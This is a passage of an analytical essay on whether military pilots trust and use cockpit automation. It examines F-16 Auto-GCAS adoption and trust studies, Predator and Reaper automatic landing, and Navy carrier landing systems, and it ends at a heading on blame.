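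Air Force funding for the work ran out in 1996, so the team looked abroad, and Sweden joined. The nuisance limit was developed during flight tests in 1997. The first programme devoted to Auto-GCAS followed in 1998, with a version that worked across the F-16's full range of flight. In 2000 and 2001 the team demonstrated it to Air Combat Command and to the Pentagon office that oversees live-fire testing.

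In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered all the services to halve their accidents. The Pentagon's Defense Safety Oversight Council then studied the case for installing Auto-GCAS on fighters and attack aircraft. It found in 2005–06 that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems, and that fighters could reach the Secretary's target only with Auto-GCAS. The council provided $2.5 million to start a new programme, whose research and testing ran from 2008 to 2010. Engineers spent the next few years fitting the system to production F-16s, and the Air Force brought it into the fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*).

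Brill and colleagues write in their slides that the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", but they give no evidence for this, such as a survey, a date or the name of anybody who resisted. Other sources give the claim limited support. Lyons and colleagues call pilots' acceptance an ongoing concern, and Koltai and colleagues mention that opponents may have spread rumours about the system. Before 1997, however, Auto-GCAS had no tested nuisance limit and did not yet work in all the conditions in which pilots flew. Those were reasonable grounds for keeping it out of the fleet, whatever a pilot thought of automation in general.

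The years from 1998 to 2006 are harder to excuse, since by then the team had a full system and had shown it to the command that would use it. Koltai and colleagues learned in interviews that combat systems often get funded before safety systems, and that people often thought of Auto-GCAS as "just a safety system". The history fits this well, since work sped up after the Secretary made reducing accidents a priority. The $2.5 million that restarted the work was a small fraction of the price of one F-16. A service that wanted the system badly could have found that money sooner, though the full programme cost more.

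Pilots' attitudes may also have influenced funding, because pilots and former pilots help to set an air force's priorities. Koltai and colleagues report that some people in the Air Force told one another that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak". On this view, good pilots do not crash, so they do not need a system that prevents crashes. An official who believed this would probably give Auto-GCAS a low priority, even if they did not object to automation itself. Crashes are also a very bad way to select pilots, because hard turns can make even a capable pilot lose consciousness. Nearly all the test pilots in the study mentioned a colleague who had died in this kind of crash.

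Advocates of Auto-GCAS responded by telling officials and pilots that it would improve combat performance as well as safety. They were partly describing the same machine in a way that suited their audience, much as the advertisement in Leung and colleagues' cooking experiment did. Koltai and colleagues found that the credentials of the person making the case also mattered.

Immature technology can explain most of the delay up to 1998, and low priority is the better-documented reason for the delay after that. Pilots' pride may well have contributed to the low priority, but nobody has measured how much. For most of those 30 years, pilots in ordinary F-16 squadrons had no Auto-GCAS to switch on, so the case is a weaker example of disuse by pilots than Brill and colleagues suggest.

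### What test pilots and engineers thought of it

Before the system entered service, Koltai and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots, 14 men and one woman aged 28 to 65. All had flown Auto-GCAS at least once and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. The researchers also watched test missions, attended conferences and joined pilots at meals and after work, which helped them gain the confidence of a small, busy community.

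Eleven of the pilots marked on a chart how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, against how capable they thought it was. As in Lee and See's chart, the diagonal represented calibrated trust. The pilots tended to start below the diagonal and move close to it, but remain slightly under. They said their training had taught them a "healthy skepticism."

This is encouraging, but the chart recorded pilots' own opinion of the system's capability, so it cannot show whether their trust matched its real performance. They also marked their earlier trust from memory. Still, it may be best for pilots to end up trusting this particular system slightly too little. A sceptical pilot gets the full benefit of Auto-GCAS by leaving it on, whereas one who trusts it too much may start to rely on it.

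The researchers then asked how much automation the pilots would accept, using a scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank that runs from 1, where a person does essentially everything, to 10, where the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Of those who answered, 64% said they would be comfortable with level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the person what it did. Niedober and colleagues give the figure as 65%. Neither figure is possible if all 15 pilots answered, since nine would be 60% and ten 67%. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings.

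That is a high level for people whose profession values control. Koltai and colleagues suggest that long and positive experience made it acceptable, and the low ratings from less experienced users fit that explanation. The ratings would also fit if the keenest pilots tended to seek out more work on the system. The group is too small to tell from the ratings whether the experience or the enthusiasm came first.

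Lyons and colleagues analysed the same interviews and concluded that the absence of false alarms was the biggest factor in the test pilots' trust. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests and the warning they got from the chevrons. They valued the recovery because a wings-level 5 g pull was close to what they had learned to do in that situation. Some had begun to trust Auto-GCAS before flying it because they thought highly of the engineers and managers.

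Like the pilots, the engineers were not ready to trust their own product without testing it. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, aged 26 to 59, and interviewed 12. They too reported starting with too little trust and ending slightly below the diagonal. Because they felt responsible for the test pilots' lives, they wanted data before believing that the system worked. Twelve of the 15 (80%) chose level 7 for themselves, but only 46% predicted that pilots would choose it. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that engineers understood pilots well. Although level 7 was the most common prediction, more than half of the engineers guessed wrong.

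One engineer put two marks on the chart for pilots' trust, one for whether the system would save the aircraft and another for whether it would avoid interfering with the pilot. This is what Lee and See mean by specificity. A pilot could be completely confident that Auto-GCAS would pull up in time and still switch it off for fear that it would pull up during an attack.

### "Good for my colleagues"

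Several of the test pilots thought Auto-GCAS would benefit their colleagues and stressed how much the fighter community needed it, but did not mention that they would be safer themselves. Koltai and colleagues connect this with the extreme confidence pilots need in combat, and cite a remark from the interviews that no pilot takes off expecting to crash. They warn that this attitude could lead to disuse of the system.

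Their concern is reasonable and has little to do with distrust of machines. Lee and Moray's participants compared their trust in a controller with their confidence in working by hand. A fighter pilot who makes the same comparison before takeoff will probably think of his or her normal flying, which is excellent. But Auto-GCAS matters only when the pilot is disoriented, overloaded or unconscious, and an unconscious pilot has almost no chance of recovering from a dive by hand. The useful comparison is with how well the pilot flies in those states, and no pilot has much experience of them to judge by.

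These findings call for caution because the sample included people who had helped develop and test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have viewed it too favourably. Test pilots also see the engineering behind an aircraft and deliberately fly it to its limits, while a squadron pilot may be briefed on the system but never feel it activate. Any opposition from this group is therefore stronger evidence than their approval, and the belief that the system is mainly for other people is a mild form of opposition.

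### Older pilots, rumours and friends in the squadron

The test pilots often told the researchers that age affected attitudes to automation. They contrasted an older "fly-by-the-seat-of-your-pants" generation with a younger "Nintendo" one that had grown up with computers and accepted them more easily. At meetings of the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, the researchers heard older pilots stress that automation could not replace the pilot. Some interviewees expected older pilots, including those who had moved into administrative jobs, to be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS.

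If the test pilots are right, the most reluctant generation was the one deciding what to buy, which recalls the veterans who disliked the Sabre's new gunsight. But the test pilots were mostly giving opinions about other people. Koltai and colleagues do not report how trust varied with age among their participants, and age is hard to separate from experience of earlier systems. A pilot who spent years listening to false "pull up" warnings has a reason to be wary that a younger colleague lacks.

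A few pilots with wide international experience guessed that pilots from countries where ground controllers direct the flying, or from East Asian cultures that value conformity, might comply more readily with Auto-GCAS. No foreign pilots took part, so this is only what some Americans expect of them.

False rumours about the system were circulating before it reached the squadrons. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that it did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Other pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. The researchers partly blame the military's many acronyms and the similar names of different systems. The warning-only system on older F-16s was called GCAS, so its false alarms could easily have made pilots distrust its successor.

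Pilots familiar with the system can correct such mistakes. The test pilots said they would be more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot, rather than a manager or an engineer, presented it. A fellow pilot can say from experience whether the system interrupts an attack, and shows by example that a good pilot can use it without losing face. The best advocates may be those who have seen it work, such as O'Sullivan, a pilot who told Edwards Air Force Base that "it does what it's supposed to and it works".

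### Do squadron pilots leave it on?

In one online survey after the system entered service, researchers measured 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots' attitudes to it, along with various psychological factors. Trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation in which they used it. Laboratory studies had found the same broad kinds of influence. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show which of these influences caused the trust.

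Only about 12% of those pilots had experienced an activation, so most had to judge Auto-GCAS by briefings, its reputation and the fact that it had never activated on their flights. The lack of activations shows that the nuisance limit works, but it is not evidence that the system would work in an emergency.

Twelve per cent of 142 is about 17 pilots, which is more than the number of aircraft the system has officially saved, so those activations cannot all have been official saves. A few pilots may have triggered the system on purpose, others might have recovered unaided, and some activations may have been nuisances. The Air Force Reserve Command mentions that testers work on fixes for problems found in the field, so "nuisance-free" is best read as the designers' aim and the test pilots' experience rather than a guarantee.

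The Air Force Research Laboratory also planned a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust developed. Lachance lists Hill, Shaw and Eielson air force bases among the first places the researchers were to visit, along with bases in Italy and South Korea and several Air National Guard units. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the study's first year. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researchers prepared topics but let the conversation depart from them, so pilots could raise complaints the researchers had not anticipated. Unlike the earlier study, the field study could follow the trust of pilots who had not helped to build the system.

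There seems to be no public figure for how often operational pilots switch Auto-GCAS off. Lyons and colleagues note that pilots can do so but don't give a rate. This is a serious gap because the rate is the most direct measure of disuse. Attitudes are a poor substitute, since a pilot might praise the system in an interview but switch it off before every low-level flight.

Some circumstances favour leaving Auto-GCAS on. O'Sullivan and a student pilot from the same squadron said their checklist included checking that it was on. Once on, it needs no attention. Lee and Moray's participants rarely changed a setting, and similar inertia would help keep pilots from turning it off. The system must also have been on during every flight in which it saved an aircraft. But estimating how often it is on when needed would require both the number of aircraft it saved and the number of equipped aircraft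 that hit the ground with it off.

Even if we knew how often pilots switched the system off, we would still need to know when and why. Problems found in the field were fixed, which suggests that some pilots had good reason to complain about particular situations. Switching the system off only in those situations would show well-calibrated trust, while switching it off for every flight because "I don't crash" would be disuse.

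### Flying lower because the system is there

Engineers did not intend Auto-GCAS to change how pilots fly, but three of the 15 test pilots said it would. Two of the three had long experience of the system and had watched other pilots use it. One pilot said he flew "lower more comfortably" with it. Koltai and colleagues count this as misuse. They point out that fighter pilots look for an advantage in every tool they have, so a professional identity that makes some pilots dismiss the system could lead others to exploit it.

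Because the chevrons show how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery, a pilot could use them to fly just above the limit. But they also warn the pilot of the pull-up and give him or her a chance to recover first. The test pilots disagreed about whether the display should be on by default. Those who test systems during development mostly wanted it off, while those who test whether a finished system suits operational use mostly wanted it on. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to see whether pilots with the chevrons flew lower than pilots without them.

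This kind of misuse seems very unlikely to bring the number of crashes back to its old level. The designers estimated that Auto-GCAS would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this type, and at that rate pilots would have to get into 50 times as many fatal situations to cancel out the benefit. But the 98% comes from accidents in which nobody was counting on a rescue. Pilots who deliberately flew close to the limit would get into different emergencies, and an error in the system's terrain map would leave them less room. They would also be in more danger if they flew the same way when the system was off or had failed.

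Advocates had presented Auto-GCAS as a combat improvement, so a pilot who heard this might reasonably try to use it as a "combat tool", which Koltai and colleagues and Lyons and colleagues both warn against. A pilot could also have a sound reason to fly lower, such as staying below enemy radar, and accept a little more risk from the ground in return for less from missiles. Whether this is misuse depends on the mission as well as the system.

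### Saves, and the spread to other aircraft

The first save came soon after the system entered service. By February 2015, according to Lachance, it had been credited with keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. In 2017, Brill and colleagues counted four confirmed saves. Lockheed Martin now counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved; the extra pilot is presumably because one of the F-16s had two seats. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an older total.

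Lockheed Martin's figure may also be out of date. In December 2026 the head of its Israeli business said that Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company's web page gives the same numbers next to text that still describes events of 2019 and 2020 as plans.

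The most convincing saves are those in which the pilot could not have done anything. Lockheed Martin describes a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. As his F-16 fell, the system rolled it upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself. Saves in which the pilot was awake are less certain, because the pilot might have noticed the ground in the remaining second or so.

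Lockheed Martin says the system operates on more than 600 of the Air Force's F-16s. Older F-16s with analogue flight-control computers needed extra digital hardware to run it. Expansion and upgrades were still under way in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the office that manages the aircraft expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime. Israel is buying it for its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

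The US Navy has moved more slowly, although it could use the Air Force's results. In 2018 Captain David Kindley, who managed the Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornet programme, told reporters that his superiors had directed him to pursue the system after a House committee called for it. He said installing it would not be difficult but testing it could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground", Defense Daily reports. Congress's request went largely unanswered for years, according to Aviation Week. In October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, the Super Hornet's electronic-warfare version, hit terrain near Mount Rainier in Washington State, killing both crew members.

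Super Hornets already had a system that warned of terrain but left the recovery to the pilot. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy called automatic recovery a "significant safety improvement" that could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades (quoted in *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, The Aviationist, 2025). *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Navy testers had shown that an automatic version of the warning system was ready for the older Hornet. The Navy has since decided to begin installing Auto-GCAS on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

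These accounts of the Navy's delay mention cost and slow official responses, but not resistance from pilots. This gives some support to the view that safety systems are delayed because they rank low in the budget, although people are unlikely to admit in budget papers or press briefings that pilots disliked an idea. But by 2018 the Navy could no longer argue that automatic recovery was unproven on a fighter.

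## Manual and automatic landing: the Predator drone and the aircraft carrier

In the 2000s, qualified pilots landed the US Air Force's Predator drones by hand, while computers landed the Army's Shadow and Sky Warrior drones. Critics accused the Air Force of clinging to tradition. The Predator looks like a case of disuse by an institution, and a simpler one than Auto-GCAS, because the Army was already using the kind of system that the Air Force had not bought. But the accident figures support the critics less well than they believed.

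### How the two services landed their drones

The Predator was a propeller-driven surveillance aircraft that later carried missiles. Its pilot sat on the ground with a joystick, rudder pedals and the picture from a forward-looking camera that covered only 30 degrees, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes*, Brigadier General Guy Walsh, whose wing launched and landed Predators at Kandahar in Afghanistan, compares this view to "looking through a soda straw". He also says a Predator was so light by the end of a mission that landing it in a strong crosswind was almost like flying a paper aeroplane. Crews in Nevada flew most of each mission by satellite, and a crew at Kandahar handled takeoff and landing over a local radio link.

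The Army's Tactical Automatic Landing System used a small tracking radar on the ground. A transponder on the drone sent its position to the radar's antenna, which followed the drone's direction and angle above the horizon. A computer compared the drone's position with its planned path to the runway and sent the drone commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the drone too far off the path, the computer broke off the approach, flew the drone around and tried again.

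While a Shadow was landing, its crew could not see the aircraft and had no picture from it. According to Williams, they relied on an observer outside to tell them when it had touched down, and then sent a command to stop the engine.

### The Predators lost by 2009

In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing out of its Predator budget. Stars and Stripes' *Official* quotes him saying that the Army had lost only "an insignificant fraction" of its drones, and that he had ordered the Air Force to adopt automatic landing as fast as possible. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) presented his remarks as an attack on the Air Force's philosophy of using fully qualified pilots when the Army was doing better with cheaply trained operators.

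Young's spokesman, Chris Isleib, then sent reporters corrected figures, which appear in the commentary *No Robot in the Loop Here!* (2009). The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the military's most serious category of accident. Human error accounted for 36% of the losses, and about 15% happened during landing.

Fifteen per cent of 65 is about 10 aircraft. Other statements from the same week lead to similar numbers. A defence official told Stars and Stripes that roughly half of the human-error losses happened during landing, which makes about 12. According to Malenic, in *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones*, Young thought that automatic landing could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses, or about 11. At $3 million to $4 million each, 10 to 12 lost Predators cost $30 million to $48 million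 over 15 years.

That was worth saving, but some of the coverage suggested a much bigger problem. Malenic opens by linking the missing feature to the loss of a third of the fleet in crash landings, but that third includes losses from serious accidents of every kind. *No Robot in the Loop Here!* refers to "dozens of crashes" that automatic landing might have prevented. Officials expected losses to fall by 25%, but that estimate included improvements to the ground stations. If Young did not allow for crashes caused by automatic landing systems, the net saving would also have been a little smaller than his figure.

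### Did automatic landing work better?

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Isleib also said that ground station problems caused many of the human-error losses, and that he had no Army data to compare with the Air Force's. Without those data, Young's claim about the Army is hard to check.

Williams's study is the best independent evidence, although it appeared five years earlier. It covers 12 serious Predator accidents between December 1999 and December 2003. Human factors contributed to eight of them, but only one of the eight involved a landing error. Six involved mistakes in procedure, including two accidents that automatic landing would not have prevented. In one, a crew taking over a Predator from another ground station went through the checklist in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. In the other, the pilot accidentally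 started a program that erased the aircraft's memory in flight.

These accidents also show why a pilot might have hesitated to let the Predator's computers do more. The pilot's main display did not show whether the autopilot was on, and the flight controls did nothing while it was on. Turning it off took four menus and about seven seconds, so the autopilot barely met McDaniel's rule that pilots must be able to override automation.

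Williams's counts also allow a comparison between drones that people landed and drones that computers landed. The Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer both had a pilot standing outside with a control box like a hobbyist's. (Left and right were reversed whenever the aircraft flew towards the pilot, which helps to explain the number of landing errors.)

| Drone | How it landed | Accidents | Landing errors or landing-system failures |
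|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | By hand, from outside | 32 | 7 (22%) |
| Pioneer | By hand, from outside | 239 | 46 (19%) |
| Predator | By hand, from a ground station | 12 | 1 (8%) |
| Shadow | Automatically | 24 | 6 (25%) |

Landing accounted for about the same share of accidents in the Hunter, which was landed by a pilot, as in the Shadow, which belonged to the same service but landed automatically. Automation eliminated the pilot's landing errors, but failures of the landing system replaced them. These shares don't account for how often each aircraft landed. If the Shadow made far more landings per accident, its system was safer than a Hunter pilot. The Predator's figure is not quite comparable with the others because it covers only the most serious accidents.

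One Shadow accident led to a second. The landing system failed and damaged the aircraft, and its broken antenna did not receive the crew's command to stop the engine. The same crew then took control of another Shadow that was coming in to land. The ground station was still sending the command, so the second Shadow's engine stopped and the aircraft crashed too.

The Shadow's system may well have improved after 2004. Russ Walker of AAI, the company that makes the Shadow, told Route Fifty that the Shadow had flown more than 100,000 missions with the system, and that the system had caused "very few landing incidents in my memory". This is a manufacturer's recollection and doesn't include the number of incidents.

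The two services' aircraft also differed greatly in size and price. A Shadow weighed 330 pounds and cost $325,000, while a Predator weighed 2,250 pounds and cost $2.4 million without its sensors. The Army's Sky Warrior was much closer to the Predator, but the Army did not expect it to be ready for combat until about 2013, so the Army's record in 2009 must have rested mainly on smaller drones. The Army's accident records were also sparser. Williams notes that the Army had only recently begun to classify drones as aircraft and had previously treated their accidents like those of ground vehicles.

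Raw loss rates are also misleading because new types of aircraft crash more often than established ones, as Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) explain in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. But by the end of that period, Predators had flown about 141,000 hours in total, while A-10s had flown more than four million.

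Jaussi and Hoffmann also collect four studies of accidents to Predators and similar drones. The share involving human error ranges from 42% to 79%, partly because the studies covered different years and counted different kinds of event. The official 36% is therefore probably not an exaggeration, but "human error" covers much more than poor flying. In November 2004, for example, a Predator pilot who was landing early because of a navigation fault forgot to turn off the automatic airspeed hold, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1L Predator accident report released* (2005) gives the cause as pilot error. One could equally blame the design, which left the pilot flying by hand with part of the automation still on.

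### The Air Force's reasons

Air & Space Forces Magazine, which the Air Force's professional association publishes, defended the service, saying that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator and that the one on the Air Force's much larger Global Hawk drone was too heavy. The Pentagon had also told the Air Force to put as many drones over Iraq and Afghanistan as it could. The Air Force was keeping 35 patrols in the air at once and planned to reach 50 by 2011, so taking aircraft away for modification would have left fewer for patrols.

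The magazine added that the Air Force had already dealt with a leading cause of landing accidents, the delay in commands sent by satellite from pilots in the United States. The Air Force removed most of the delay by moving landing crews to bases near the fighting. *No Robot in the Loop Here!* overlooks this change when it criticizes having pilots land drones from Nevada.

The same commentary suspects that the real reason was tradition, and the nostalgia of a service that was turning from "swashbuckling" fliers into systems operators. Its author offers no evidence for this and says he would be glad to learn of a better reason. The Global Hawk is evidence against the simplest version of his theory. Its crews planned the whole flight in advance, including takeoff and landing, and then mostly monitored it. An Air Force that objected on principle to computers landing its aircraft would not have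 bought it. (The Global Hawk had its own troubles. Faulty planning software once told it to taxi at 155 knots, and it ran off the runway.)

Tradition may still have shaped the Predator. Its designers gave it a stick and pedals, so flying it was recognisably a pilot's job, and its qualified pilots would have seen landing by hand as normal. An institution can under-use automation in this way without anyone deciding to reject it. But we can conclude at most from the 2009 figures that the Air Force probably lost about ten aircraft that a mature landing system might have saved, and that it did not yet have a suitable one.

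### Automatic landing reaches the Reaper

An Air Force officer said in 2009 that the service would eventually fit automatic landing to its large drones, according to Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses*. The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018. Its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, made its first automatic landing in Air Force service on 7 August that year, Global Military Communications reports in *USAF completes first auto-land using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018).

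Testing continued until October 2020. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing* lists successful landings with the control link lost and in heavy crosswinds, which had troubled Walsh's pilots. Operational test pilots first tried the system in February 2021 (Rio Rosado, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*). That August, the 489th Attack Squadron became the first attack squadron in its wing to use it. Aviation Week's *USAF MQ-9s Ready For Autoland, Takeoff Upgrade* put the system's release to the whole operational fleet in 2022.

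The Army's Sky Warrior was a version of the Predator that landed itself, so a lack of suitable technology explains the delay less well after it entered service. By the time the Air Force adopted automatic landing, it was also giving a different reason from Young's. Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability* calls the system a key part of plans to operate Reapers from many scattered bases. If the aircraft can land itself, the Air Force doesn't need to send a landing crew to each base. Student pilots now learn to take off and land by satellite, supervising while the computer flies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

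Tests and exercises show that the system can land the Reaper, but the Air Force does not seem to have published a comparison of landing accidents before and after the change, which would help estimate how many aircraft the system has saved.

### The Reaper lost at Kanoya

A Reaper flown by a crew from the same 489th Attack Squadron crashed at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* puts the loss at $21.5 million. The pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft was too high above its approach path, so he took over and landed it by hand.

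The touchdown was normal, and the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle. Three seconds later the aircraft lost the signal from the ground station. A program designed for this emergency set the engine to full power, and the Reaper took off again by itself. Six seconds after it left the ground, the signal returned and the pilot regained control, with his throttle still at idle. The engine dropped to idle, and within four seconds the aircraft slowed so much that it stalled. The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward 11 seconds after getting control back, but he also raised the nose too steeply, which made the stall worse. The Reaper hit the runway four seconds later.

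The investigators found that the causes were the lost signal and the crew's failure to follow the go-around procedure. The pilot should have moved the throttle forward to match what the computer was doing, or switched off the ground transmitter so that the computer kept control. The crew had missed a loud beep, a red warning and a change in the camera picture. They had trouble with the link every day of their deployment.

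Automation therefore contributed to the loss, but the automatic landing system didn't cause it, because that system wasn't flying the aircraft. The danger arose when a program took control without the pilot noticing, then gave it back without allowing for the position of his throttle. According to the report, the aircraft reverted to the pilot's settings because it had not been in autonomous flight when the signal failed. If the automatic system had been landing the aircraft, the returning signal would probably have done no harm.

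Taking over was not clearly disuse either. The investigators did not count it among the causes, and a pilot who thinks an automatic approach has gone wrong is supposed to act. The override was sensible but unlucky, because it put the aircraft into the only mode in which a brief loss of signal could destroy it.

### Automatic landing on aircraft carriers

Naval pilots have been able to land automatically for much longer. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode* dates the first automatic carrier landing at sea to 1957. The Navy's system has three modes. In Mode I, a computer lands the aircraft using the ship's radar. In Mode II, the pilot follows guidance on a cockpit display, and in Mode III, the pilot follows spoken instructions from a radar operator.

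No reliable figure for how often pilots use Mode I seems to be public. The Navy intended it for approaches in which the pilot can't see the ship, so landing by hand in clear weather was normal practice, not disuse. *Carrier Landing* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that pilots completed 26% of the automatic landings they attempted in 1983 and 1984 and 29% in 1985, when the Navy's goal was 70%.

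The radar on the ships was working more than 90% of the time. Equipment on the aircraft caused 73% of the failed attempts in 1984 and 1985, especially a device that helped the ship's radar track the aircraft. Maintenance crews gave this equipment low priority because an aircraft could fly without it. Tuning it on an F-14 took an estimated 36 hours and required fully spreading the wings, which a carrier has little room for. Poor maintenance and low use seem to have reinforced each other. Pilots had little reason to depend on a system that failed about three times in four, so squadrons had little reason to maintain it.

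Schrum (2007), a naval aviator, drew on his own flying and testing in *F/A-18A-D Hornet Current and Future Utilization of Mode I* to argue that Hornet pilots should land automatically more often at night and in bad weather. He thought attitudes were part of the problem, writing of "deeply rooted fleet squadron paradigms", and wanted commanders to create a climate that supported automatic landings. He also recommended more training for aircrew and maintainers.

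Carrier pilots have a professional reason to land by hand, because landing signal officers grade their landings and the grades affect their standing. In *Automatic carrier landing limitations*, a post on a flight-simulator forum, an anonymous contributor, ShockerGuy (2013), writes that automatic landings earn no grade, so pilots avoid them unless they are very tired. If this is true, the system deprives pilots of credit, like the automatic fishing rod in Leung and colleagues' experiment. But an anonymous forum post is weak evidence, and the same post says that the system can disconnect at bad moments, which would also give pilots a reason to avoid it.

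Accounts of how well automatic carrier landing works in bad weather conflict. According to a 1985 paper cited by Jaussi and Hoffmann, the Hornet's version can land safely in poor visibility, rough seas and turbulence. Adam Daymude, a former Growler pilot, told 19FortyFive that automatic systems work in calm conditions but struggle unpredictably in rough weather, and sometimes cut power at a critical moment. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, they cope with bad weather but can't land aircraft quickly enough. If either of the last two accounts is right, most pilots had practical reasons to land by hand, whatever they thought of the grades.

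### Precision Landing Mode

The Navy's newer system, Precision Landing Mode (originally called MAGIC CARPET), helps pilots land without taking over from them. In the last 18 seconds of a conventional approach, a pilot makes 200 to 300 small corrections, according to AOPA. Precision Landing Mode coordinates the engines and control surfaces so that the pilot can adjust the aircraft's path directly. When the pilot moves the stick, the flaps change the lift while the nose stays at a constant angle. Experienced users often need fewer than ten corrections.

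The U.S. Naval Institute's article reports that an aircraft missed the arresting wires only once in 598 approaches with the system. The share of approaches that ended with the aircraft safely aboard rose from 92% to 98%. These figures come from a retired test pilot who helped to develop the system, and the article doesn't describe the conditions. Still, the Navy has trusted them enough to make some large decisions.

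Carrier strike groups have used the system since 2017. *Super Hornet FRS Squadron Marks a First, Qualifies Naval Aviators Using PLM* (Stratchko, 2021) describes the first new pilots to qualify with it, in February 2021. By then the Navy had fitted the whole Super Hornet fleet with a version that has full backups. NAVAIR (2021), the command that develops naval aircraft, said the system cut training requirements for carrier qualification by up to 50%. DVIDS, a military news service, reports that the Navy successfully flight-tested similar landing assistance on an H-60 helicopter in February 2026.

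Test pilots' reviews were overwhelmingly positive, and the commander of the squadron that trained the first new pilots said they were less anxious and more confident. Most objections concern what pilots will no longer learn. Student jet pilots used to land on a carrier as the final rite of passage before earning their wings. The last to do so in the ordinary training programme landed in March 2025, according to White (2025), in *Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn 'Wings of Gold'*. Students now do it later, in the aircraft they will fly in service. The Navy said it made the change because technology had improved and it needed to train pilots faster.

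TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots* quotes an experienced strike fighter pilot who said in 2020 that carrier qualification is "more than catching the wire" because it shows how a person copes with the stress of the carrier. The pilot is partly defending a tradition, but is also making a claim about training that the Navy could test. Sterling Gilliam, a retired captain who directs the Navy's aviation museum, values the tradition but still thinks dropping the graduation requirement makes sense.

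The worry about lost skill has some support. *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings* (Panella, Roberts and Utterberg, 2021) analysed graded landings from before the new system was in general use. Most of the skill loss among Super Hornet and Hornet pilots occurred between 10 and 50 days after their last landing. Pilots who rarely land without the new system would therefore be out of practice within weeks. How much this matters depends on how often they would need to land without it. The U.S. Naval Institute's article argues that any electrical failure bad enough to disable the system would also make a manual landing impossible. Panella and colleagues had too little data on the new system to estimate its effect on skill.

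### Do pilots prefer help that leaves them flying?

The two carrier systems seem to show that pilots accept help more readily when they still do the landing themselves. This would match the behavior of the would-be bakers, who resisted the bread-maker but not the dough-mixer, and of the forecasters, who accepted an algorithm once they could adjust its answers.

But Precision Landing Mode preserves less of the pilot's skilled work than it appears to. Landing used to take hundreds of corrections and now takes about ten, though the pilot still controls the stick and keeps the responsibility and the credit. Naval aviators welcomed the mode, which suggests that they care less about keeping landing difficult than about landing the aircraft themselves, or simply getting aboard safely.

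The comparison can't separate those two motives, because the assisted system also worked better. The old automatic mode failed in most attempts in the 1980s and, by some accounts, was slow and unreliable in rough weather later. The Navy also fitted the new system throughout the Super Hornet fleet and taught it to every new pilot, so its wide use is only partly the pilots' choice. The F-35C could provide a fairer test, since it has both precision landing assistance and a newer automatic landing system that uses satellite navigation instead of radar. If the automatic system proved as fast and reliable as the assisted one and pilots still preferred to fly the approach themselves, pride in landing would explain their preference much better than it explains that of pilots in the 1980s.

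## Who is blamed, and how blame affects the use of advice

When a computer lands an aircraft badly, the pilot still has to explain the landing. Pilots may therefore refuse an aid just because they expect more blame for a mistake made with it than for the same mistake made alone, even if they trust the aid completely and take no pride in the job it does.

### What a fighter pilot answers for

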